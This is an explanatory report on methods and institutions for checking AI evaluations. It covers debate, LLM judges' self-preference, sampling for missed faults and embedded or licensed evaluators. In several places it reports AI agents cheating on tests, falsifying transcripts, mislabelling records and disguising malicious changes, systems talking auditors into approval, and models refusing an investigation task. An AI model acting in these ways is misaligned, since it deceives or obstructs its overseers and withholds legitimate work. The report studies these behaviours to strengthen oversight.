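AI can also make human reviewers better. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. Reviewers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws, including some in summaries that people had written to mislead. Critiques address the problem of omissions because they can point to a passage in the source that the summary left out.

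*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), also from OpenAI, applied the idea to computer code. The AI critic caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. The combination worked partly because a programmer can check the relevant line of code to see whether a reported bug is real.

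In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a person who can't easily check either one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the human judges couldn't read. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers.

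Part of this gain came from hearing from someone who had read the story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), using human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after hearing a debate and 74% of the time after hearing a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues also found that debate had an advantage of about 10% over a single AI adviser when judges assessed claims about COVID-19.

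Earlier experiments were less encouraging. Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people short arguments for and against possible answers to hard reading questions. The arguments didn't help people answer more accurately, even with a round of rebuttals.

These results are compatible with the experiments on persuasion. Jones's participants heard one assistant that nobody contradicted, while the debate judges heard two debaters, each with a reason to expose the other's errors. In Khan and colleagues' debates, software also marked which quotations appeared in the story, so the judges had some evidence that neither debater could fake.

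In these experiments, one debater always had the right answer to defend. That might not be true in an AI evaluation, where both sides of an argument about an agent's behaviour may overlook the same transcript, especially if they run on the same model. If debaters see only a part of the record that a machine selected, they also can't quote what it left out. Debate would probably work best on a narrow question, such as whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule, with both sides free to search the whole record.

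Simply giving experts an AI system may not help them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement. The benefits seem larger when physicians are trained to use AI or when the AI is part of a planned workflow.

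### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, among others, as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

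Article 14 also covers automation bias, requiring that overseers be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this into questions for companies, such as whether the interface helps reduce automation bias and whether overseers know how that bias could harm applicants. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

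These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 14 would not normally apply to an evaluator who uses AI to summarise a frontier model's transcripts, but it is a prominent example of a law that relies on people to catch a machine's errors.

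In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't do the kind of oversight the policies require. He argued that the policies then do harm, because a human overseer makes a faulty system seem acceptable. The agency and the company that sold the system can also blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

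The experiments support the first part of his argument, at least as it applies to awareness. Gaudeul and colleagues told professionals that their AI might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as much as others followed the fair AI. Jones and colleagues told participants that the assistant might be wrong and to think critically, but a consistently wrong assistant still persuaded many of them. Making overseers aware of a bias is easy, but it doesn't seem to do much unless they can also check the output.

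Human oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions British child welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's bad advice and people who took control of autonomous cars in time. Green's objection is also weaker against letting overseers stop a system, which is useful even if they miss most errors. The objection applies best when an organisation defends a doubtful system by pointing to the person who signs off on its decisions.

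Green would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and to put that evidence through public review, before adopting an algorithm. While the EU was still negotiating the Act, Walter (2023) similarly recommended using human overseers only where they have been shown to prevent harm. An organisation could plant errors to measure how many mistakes overseers catch under their normal workload. It would have to plant them before the system decides which cases to send for review, because an overseer who catches every error they see is of little use if the system sends them only 6 errors out of 378.

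## How well AI systems review records, and how to check their accounts

Around the start of September 2026, researchers reported on another gathering of AI agents. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. The researchers also published the wiki's logs, so others could test whether AI systems given the same logs would reach the same findings.

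### A benchmark for AI investigators

The post *How good are slop-vestigators?* introduces such a test, MessageBoardAuditBench. Its builders picked 40 findings from the human report and dropped two that nobody could have reached from the logs alone. They gave the logs to twelve models and asked each to write a report of 2,500 to 3,000 words on what had happened and why. Each model had three attempts at each time limit: 10 minutes, 30 minutes and two hours.

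Coverage of the 38 findings counts for 70% of the score, and how well the report's opening summary tells the story counts for the other 30%. An Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, graded both parts. It gave each finding a mark from 0 to 1, and the builders counted marks of 0.5 or lower as zero, so a vague partial match earned nothing.

The builders checked the grader, Fable, less carefully on findings than on summaries. They scored 36 summaries before looking at Fable's scores, and Fable agreed with them 91% of the time about which of two clearly different summaries was better. For findings, they scored one report, and Fable came within 0.1 of their marks in 26 of 30 cases. But they had seen Fable's marks and adjusted where they disagreed, so this agreement rate is probably too high.

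| Model | Developer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 45.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 38.4% |

Opus 5's score partly reflects work by Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic's models sometimes refused the task, and all of Opus 5's two-hour runs and two of its three 30-minute runs switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Fable 5.1 refused every time, so it could only grade the investigations.

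More time usually helped. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% in 10 minutes, 38.8% in 30 minutes and 48.6% in two hours. GPT-6 Astra, though newer and generally stronger, did worse with two hours than with 30 minutes. Part of its problem was choosing what to report. When the builders asked for a longer report of 5,000 words, Astra's coverage rose by 6 percentage points, twice the gain of the next most improved model. The original limit was partly the result of a mistake by an AI agent, which counted only the first part of the human report when the builders asked it to count the prose.

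A score of 50% means the model missed, or covered too vaguely, much of what the human investigators thought worth saying, not that half of its report is wrong. A model would get no credit for a true finding that the humans had overlooked. Neither part of the score directly counts invented claims, so the benchmark is little help in judging how far to trust what a report does contain.

The benchmark also leaves out some of the hardest work in the Hugging Face investigation. Wijk and colleagues had to notice that OpenAI's first transcripts were incomplete, ask for more, and work out which entries agents had falsified. The models in the benchmark get a fixed set of logs and can't request more. The builders acknowledge this, and guess from their experience with coding agents that models aren't very good at asking for more information. The logs contain wiki pages and site records but not the agents'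 private reasoning, which was central to the Hugging Face case.

### Who the agents belonged to

OpenAI's models often concluded that a swarm of AI agents had used the wiki, but they were much less likely than the other models to suggest that the swarm came from inside an AI developer, which is an important part of the story. Six of the 38 findings concern the agents' origin and OpenAI's response.

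To test whether the models were protecting their own developer, the builders made a second version of the logs, replacing "OpenAI" and "GPT" with "Anthropic" and "Claude" and changing the agents' internet addresses from Microsoft's cloud service to Amazon's. OpenAI's models were about as unlikely to trace the agents to a developer in this version. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15% on these findings with the real logs and 24% with the altered ones. A model protecting its developer would show a difference in this direction, but the builders found no statistically significant evidence that models protected their own developer.

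OpenAI's models may require stronger evidence before they make such an accusation. The test can't fully rule out loyalty, because the altered messages kept the original writing style and a model might have recognised it. The test's builders think this is unlikely, and put the chance that the models were covering up at about 5%. Whatever the cause, an investigator who used only OpenAI's models might well have missed the most important lead in the logs, which even some weaker models from other developers raised.

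### Judges that favour their own answers

Much of the evidence on AI reviewers comes from a simpler task, in which a model scores or ranks answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one.

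A model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Wijk and colleagues used to analyse transcripts, ranked its own answers 2.94 places higher than the other judges did, out of a possible seven.

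Naming the author of each answer reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference. The bias was smaller, at about 0.6 places, when models judged simulated consultations with patients. The doctors' review of the answers isn't finished, so the study shows that models rank their own answers higher than other judges do, but not which judge is right. A model with a particular standard for good answers will both write answers that meet it and rank them higher.

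Tasks with checkable answers leave less room for differences of taste. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), AI judges had to say whether computer code would pass certain tests, which the researchers could check by running the code. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass code that failed a test when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. These mistakes were rare, since GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall. The effect was much smaller for other models, and a few showed none.

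One objection is that a model that gets a question wrong will probably also struggle to judge answers to it, so what looks like self-preference may be uncertainty. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. The judge often voted for that one too. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in the experiments they repeated, mostly with models that are now old, but some bias remained. Pombal and colleagues tried to address the same problem by grouping programs by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio fell, but stayed between about 7 and 15 in every group except the easiest.

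Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 and then judge one another's choices. Self-preference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. But judges still scored a selection roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made it.

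These results are consistent if style and shared standards cause much of the bias when authorship is hidden, and authorship labels can add to it in some settings. Hiding authorship takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but it won't make a judge neutral about text that resembles its own.

The cause matters to a human reviewer mainly because it affects the remedy. If GPT-5.6 Sol favours its own style, a different model should judge its work more fairly. If Sol can't answer the question, a different model helps only if it can answer it. The bias could also affect MessageBoardAuditBench, where an Anthropic model graded the reports and another Anthropic model came first by about three points. Grading against a fixed list should limit any favouritism, but the lead is too small to rely on.

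### Using another developer's model

There is a fair amount of evidence that models from different developers often make the same mistakes. The most natural remedy, having another developer's model check the first one, assumes that their mistakes differ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided only about as much information as two independent judges, and it did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. In up to 28% of its comparisons, counting every vote as independent made one system look significantly better than another when a proper analysis showed no significant difference. The problem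 may be getting worse, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

There are still reasons to use another developer's model. *K-Bench* (2026), a test based on scientists' requests to AI agents, used three models as judges. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest judge but was much less strict with itself. It also ranked another OpenAI model second of nine, while the other two judges both ranked that model fourth. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. They also found that including good judges mattered more than including different ones.

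A second model can also correct obvious failures. In pilot runs of *OmniStepBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, the main judge sometimes gave points for empty outputs. Fixed rules now flag suspicious scores and send them to a judge from a different model family, which reads the full record and can reduce the score to zero. The second judge also sees the main judge's score and reasons, which could influence it. A cautious investigator would have the second model read the record before seeing the first model's conclusions.

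A model from a second developer could plausibly catch many of an analysis agent's mistakes, but this is not established because none of these studies tested a full investigation. The benchmark's findings about the agents' origin are perhaps the best sign that such a model would sometimes help.

### When the audited system answers back

AI auditors can also change their verdicts for bad reasons. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon (not the paper of the same title by Costanza-Chock and colleagues), describes an experiment with 150 borderline cases. In each case, an AI system made a decision, such as certifying a model for release, with some evidence but less than the stated policy required. An AI auditor gave a private verdict. In most cases, the first system then replied and the auditor gave a final verdict.

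In one example, a model had passed its overall test but did badly for some small-business customers. When the auditor objected, the other system admitted the gap, offered to disclose it and proposed follow-up tests. In 12% of cases, an auditor that had first objected approved after a reply like this, with or without caveats, although the reply contained no new evidence. Reminding auditors to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish as evidence reduced this to 4%.

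No auditor wrongly approved any of the 25 cases in which the audited system couldn't reply. If auditors wrongly approved 12% of such cases on average, the chance of seeing none in 25 would be only about 4%, so the replies probably did cause the change. But this is one author's informal experiment, and he deliberately chose borderline cases.

He suggests that an auditor who objects to missing evidence should approve only after receiving it or explaining why it is no longer needed. He admits that this may be too strict, because a good argument can legitimately change a reviewer's mind without new facts. A milder rule would be to publish the first verdict with the final one, much as METR published both versions of some of its reviews. Human readers could then judge whether the change made sense.

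Models can also distort records more deliberately. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next.

### Sampling what the machine left out

Suppose an analysis agent searches 10,000 transcripts for rule-breaking and flags 400. A human reviewer can read the 400 to discard false alarms, but also needs to read a random sample of the other 9,600 to check for rule-breaking the agent missed.

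If the reviewer reads 300 transcripts from the pile and finds no rule-breaking, the agent could still have missed many cases. If it had missed rule-breaking in 96 transcripts, or 1% of the pile, a sample of 300 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the agent missed no more than about 96. To lower this limit to 10, the reviewer would have to read about 2,500 transcripts, more than a quarter of the pile, and find no rule-breaking.

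Whether 96 missed cases would be a lot depends on how many the agent found. If 300 of the flagged transcripts contain real rule-breaking, the agent's recall (the share of real cases it found) is at least 300 out of 396, or 76%. If only 20 are real, its recall could be as low as 20 out of 116, or 17%, and the same clean sample offers almost no reassurance.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises all the rule-breaking in the transcripts they read. A reviewer who overlooks half of it has in effect read only 150 transcripts, and the limit rises to about 190. The calculation also assumes that the 10,000 transcripts are the whole record. Wijk and colleagues had to check this separately, by tracing messages back to the agents that wrote them.

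Lawyers have long faced this problem. In American civil cases, each side generally has to hand over relevant documents that the other side requests, and large companies may have millions to search. In a 1985 study, David Blair and M. E. Maron examined a search of about 40,000 documents for a lawsuit over a train accident. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron sampled documents that the searches had not retrieved and estimated that the lawyers had found about 20%.

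Lawyers now often use software that learns from their decisions about some documents and ranks the rest. They read the documents near the top, discard those at the bottom, and check a random sample of the discards. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the first American court decision to approve this kind of review, the plan for about three million emails included a final check of 2,399 discarded documents. Lawyers call this check an elusion test because it estimates how many relevant documents eluded the search.

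A 2018 order in a lawsuit over chicken prices, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, set out a better check. It called for a sample of 3,000 documents: 500 that human reviewers had marked relevant, 500 that they had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software had excluded before anyone read them. An expert then judged all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. This tests the human reviewers as well as the software, and prevents the expert from assuming that a discarded document is irrelevant. The order described a recall of around 70–80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not proof of one.

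Machine-assisted review can meet that standard. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared it with manual review in 2011, using five document requests from a research competition. Machine-assisted review found about 77% of the relevant documents on average, while people reading everything found about 59%. Cormack's university team had produced most of the machine-assisted results, but the competition's organisers had judged which documents were relevant.

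AI evaluators could copy the method fairly directly, but probably not the standard for how much a search may miss. If a lawyer misses a quarter of the relevant emails, the ones found often contain much the same information. An evaluator who misses a quarter of an agent's attacks may miss the worst one. Opposing lawyers also have a strong reason to challenge a weak search, while the public usually can't see an AI evaluator's discarded transcripts.

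### Planted cases and a second reviewer

When faults are rare, a random sample may contain none. Planted transcripts can measure an analysis agent's recall, just as they can test a human evaluator. If the agent finds 30 of 40 planted transcripts, its estimated recall is 75%, though the true figure could easily be anywhere from 60% to 86%.

The estimate applies to real faults only if they resemble the planted ones. People who invent cases tend to make the misconduct clear, such as by having an agent write that it is about to break a rule. In the Hugging Face attack, though, one agent described a malicious change as harmless diagnostics. Suppose the analysis agent also found 60 real faults. If it caught 75% of them, there are about 80 in total, and it missed 20. If it caught only 40% because real faults are subtler than the planted ones, there are about 150, and it missed 90.

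Faults that investigators found by other means make better test cases than invented ones. Wijk and colleagues could tell that their AI search had missed some falsified transcripts because they already knew about them. Invented examples might not have revealed this problem. However, such cases represent only faults that somebody has found.

Two reviewers can also estimate how many faults they both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture and recapture, to count animals. For example, they mark and release some fish, then see how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 faults in a record and another, working separately, finds 24, with 18 in common. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all faults, the total is 24 / 0.6, or 40. Together the reviewers found 36 different faults, so about 4 remain.

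This works only if one reviewer's finding a fault makes the other no more or less likely to find it. Suppose the record contains 60 faults, and 20 of them are too subtle for either reviewer. The reviewers could report the same results as before, and the estimate would still be 40, although 24 faults remain unfound. Correlated errors therefore make the estimate too low, just as they make a second evaluator less useful. False alarms make it too high, because two reviewers seldom invent the same fault, so somebody has to confirm each reported fault before counting it.

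Software engineers have tested the method on people who inspect programs for defects. In a large comparison published in 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the method could seriously underestimate the number of defects. Two AI models with similar blind spots would probably produce a less accurate estimate than two people. That estimate is best read as a minimum, so if it is already worrying, the reviewer has good reason to keep searching.

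### Linking claims to their sources

A reader can check a machine-written summary much faster if every claim links to the passage it came from. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype with such links for lawyers who work with long records of witness testimony. In one example, a summary mentioned a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The linked passage supported the amount, but not the claim that the policy was for life insurance.

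The prototype also checks whether facts in the testimony appear in the summary. A model first extracts a list of facts from the testimony, with page and line numbers, and the software then shows which of them are missing from the summary. Links from a summary back to its source can't show these omissions. But the model may fail to extract some facts, and a reader who sees that the summary covers every fact on the list may wrongly conclude that it is complete.

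Farzi and colleagues did not test whether lawyers catch more errors with the prototype. They cite a 2021 study in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust and reduced their editing time. Neither result shows that the experts were more accurate, and greater trust could make them less careful. Farzi and colleagues also cite research finding that leading AI legal research tools hallucinated more than 17% of the time, even though they retrieve sources before answering. A link to the source helps only if the reader follows it and checks whether the passage supports the claim.

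For AI evaluations, linking claims to transcripts should at least make false claims easier to catch, since anyone with access to the transcripts could follow the links. A claim that something is rare, such as deception in the Hugging Face attack, should instead link to the search behind it, with the number of transcripts the search covered and the number of known cases it found.

### Judging before seeing the machine's verdict

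A reviewer who reads the AI's verdict first may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes document-evaluation software that makes reviewers finish their own assessment before they can see the AI's. The software then shows the two side by side, with the evidence for each of the AI's points. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated it on a single research paper and did not measure whether it improved anyone's judgement.

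In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the idea by asking 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI system. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first didn't make them slower overall. Judging first seems to protect people's independence, but it may also lead them to reject good advice.

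This suggests keeping both verdicts and sending disagreements to a third person, instead of letting the first reviewer decide whether to change their verdict. The third person should read the original passage without knowing which verdict came from the machine.

To judge first, the reviewer must also read the evidence. That is impossible for a thousand long transcripts, but the reviewer can read a few dozen excerpts drawn at random from both the flagged and unflagged parts of the record. The reviewer can label these before seeing the machine's labels, then count how often the two sets differ and check whether the machine is usually more lenient.

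## Laws and proposals for overseeing AI evaluators

A reviewer can draw a random sample of transcripts only if somebody gives them the whole record to draw from. At the end of 2026 that was usually the developer's decision. Anyone who wants to change this has to settle who picks an evaluator, who pays it, who can dismiss it and who inspects its work. Four arrangements do so differently:

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can remove the evaluator | Who inspects its work | Access to the raw record |
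|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator invited by the developer | Developer | Developer, or the evaluator's donors | Developer | Nobody, unless the evaluator arranges it | Whatever the developer agrees to |
| Market of licensed IVOs | Usually the developer, from a licensed list | Usually the developer | Developer, or the licensing body | Licensing body | Depends on the law |
| Public body | Government | Taxpayers, or compulsory fees | Government | Courts, legislators, public auditors | Good, if the body can demand evidence |
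| Pooled fund | Fund administrator | Developers, through a compulsory fee | Designation body | Designation body | An arbitrator decides disputes |

Most external evaluations of frontier models still happen by invitation. Even UK AISI, a public body, relies on developers for access.

### Evaluators inside the developer

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman soon promised similar access at OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

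The best argument for embedded evaluators is that they can find faults nobody else could, like the gap a METR employee found in Anthropic's monitoring system. They can also examine models before release, and developers can let them in without waiting for a law.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives a developer's reasons for working closely with evaluators. Results depend heavily on the computing budget and on the "harness", the software that gives a model tools, memory and chances to retry. When UK AISI raised the budget in one cyber test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Evaluators also need to see how a model succeeded. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon would have been about 13 hours, but human reviewers found the model had cheated on some tasks, and without those successes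 the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

In its playbook, OpenAI advises evaluators on how to draw out its models' abilities and asks them to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its programming tool. This should make them less likely to underestimate a model, though evaluators who all follow the same advice may miss the same things. The playbook covers methods but not who should choose or pay the evaluator.

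Payment became an issue within a week of the pledges. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with its AI business, Faculty, testing models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Spread evenly, Anthropic's investment would be at least $200 million a year, about four times the total donations Epoch AI lists since 2022.

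Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the deal isn't exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. They wrote that frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so whether it meets these conditions depends partly on how much of that work involves Anthropic.

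Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR planned to use its own funding. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. However, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), from a Japanese news site, reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis. In the spring, Anthropic had a general veto over METR's review.

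Kalkar and colleagues cite an October Reuters report about a dispute over what evaluators may publish. They think such disputes threaten the evaluators' independence.

A METR report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research illustrates the effect redaction can have. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set out in its own safety policy.

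METR published an alarming finding about Anthropic, a company it depends on for access, although Anthropic had been saying similar things itself. But the public version leaves out some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, so outsiders can't judge whether those findings support the conclusions.

### What OpenAI's assessors may see and publish

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations:

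| Assessor | What it will examine | Some limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they can interview |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | The first phase covers one run |
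| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; access to a handful of models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its working conditions publicly as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it looks bad.

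*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs. If there were no logs and OpenAI wouldn't confirm the story, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

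In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings and can hear disputes.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, since an unreleased model ran about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

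Critics mainly object that OpenAI controls too many of the terms. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news might well keep quiet. Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, also objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that each assessor gets different terms.

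OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks it plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. He doesn't think it meets Altman's pledge. OpenAI also had reason to show it was acting. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued the company that same week, alleging some 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

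Publishing the terms of an assessment lets readers see what the assessor couldn't check. Invited evaluators can also be blunt, as when METR wrote that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. But being allowed to say that evidence is missing is much less useful than having it. Embedding evaluators in a company mainly helps when they would otherwise do poor work for lack of access, and it may make capture by the company more likely.

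### A market of licensed evaluators

In a market of independent verification organisations (IVOs), developers would hire evaluators licensed by a public or private body. Licensing should keep out the least competent evaluators. Private organisations may also find it easier than governments to hire experts and keep up with the technology.

Brundage and colleagues made a similar case for private auditors in January 2026. They also wanted readers to know how much confidence an audit deserves, and proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

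| Level | What the auditor can do | When it is realistic |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Now, since it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | Soon, for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer of the company's claims for granted and examine more of its systems and procedures | Not yet |
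| AAL-4 | Rule out that the company has deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet |

These levels measure how far readers can trust a conclusion, while Charnock and colleagues' access levels measure what an evaluator can see. If Brundage and colleagues are right that nobody can yet perform an AAL-4 audit, every current evaluation depends partly on the developer's honesty.

The proposal's conflict-of-interest rules would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and impose a waiting period on people moving between auditors and AI companies in either direction. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. The proposal calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors but does not rule out payment by the audited company in the meantime. Audit conclusions would lapse when their main assumptions no longer held, which could happen within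 days if the developer changed the model. Several authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from a larger market for audits.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues warned that developers might hire the most lenient licensed evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that couldn't get a top rating from one credit rating agency would go to another.

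Legal rewards for passing could make this worse. Under Connecticut's pilot, a verified company can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases, so a favourable evaluation is worth money. A federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. In the earlier invented example, an evaluator weighed lost fees against the chance of paying damages for its silence. Immunity would remove most of those damages, and it would cover an evaluator who becomes lenient without noticing, because that isn't wilful misconduct.

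Supporters can answer that a licensing body would inspect finished work and revoke licences. A bill in Ohio, for example, would let the state revoke the licence of an independent verification organisation (IVO) if it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. This could work if the licensing body checked for leniency as well as poor technique. Otherwise, licensing would address incompetence but leave much of the incentive for capture in place.

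### Evaluation by public bodies

A public evaluator doesn't have to sell its services to developers, and a law can let it demand evidence and act on what it finds. Companies can still fund its work, as they do in American drug regulation. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, but the agency decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell.

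Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the developer complies with the Act when its documents are not enough to tell. The office can request access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

Critics of public evaluation doubt that governments can recruit enough people with the right skills. Kalkar and colleagues cite salary caps, funding restrictions and political shifts as reasons to keep even the body that designates IVOs at some distance from government. To get around this, a public body can appoint outsiders while keeping its legal powers, as Article 92 allows the Commission to do, but they would come from the same small field, with the same former colleagues and often the same outlook.

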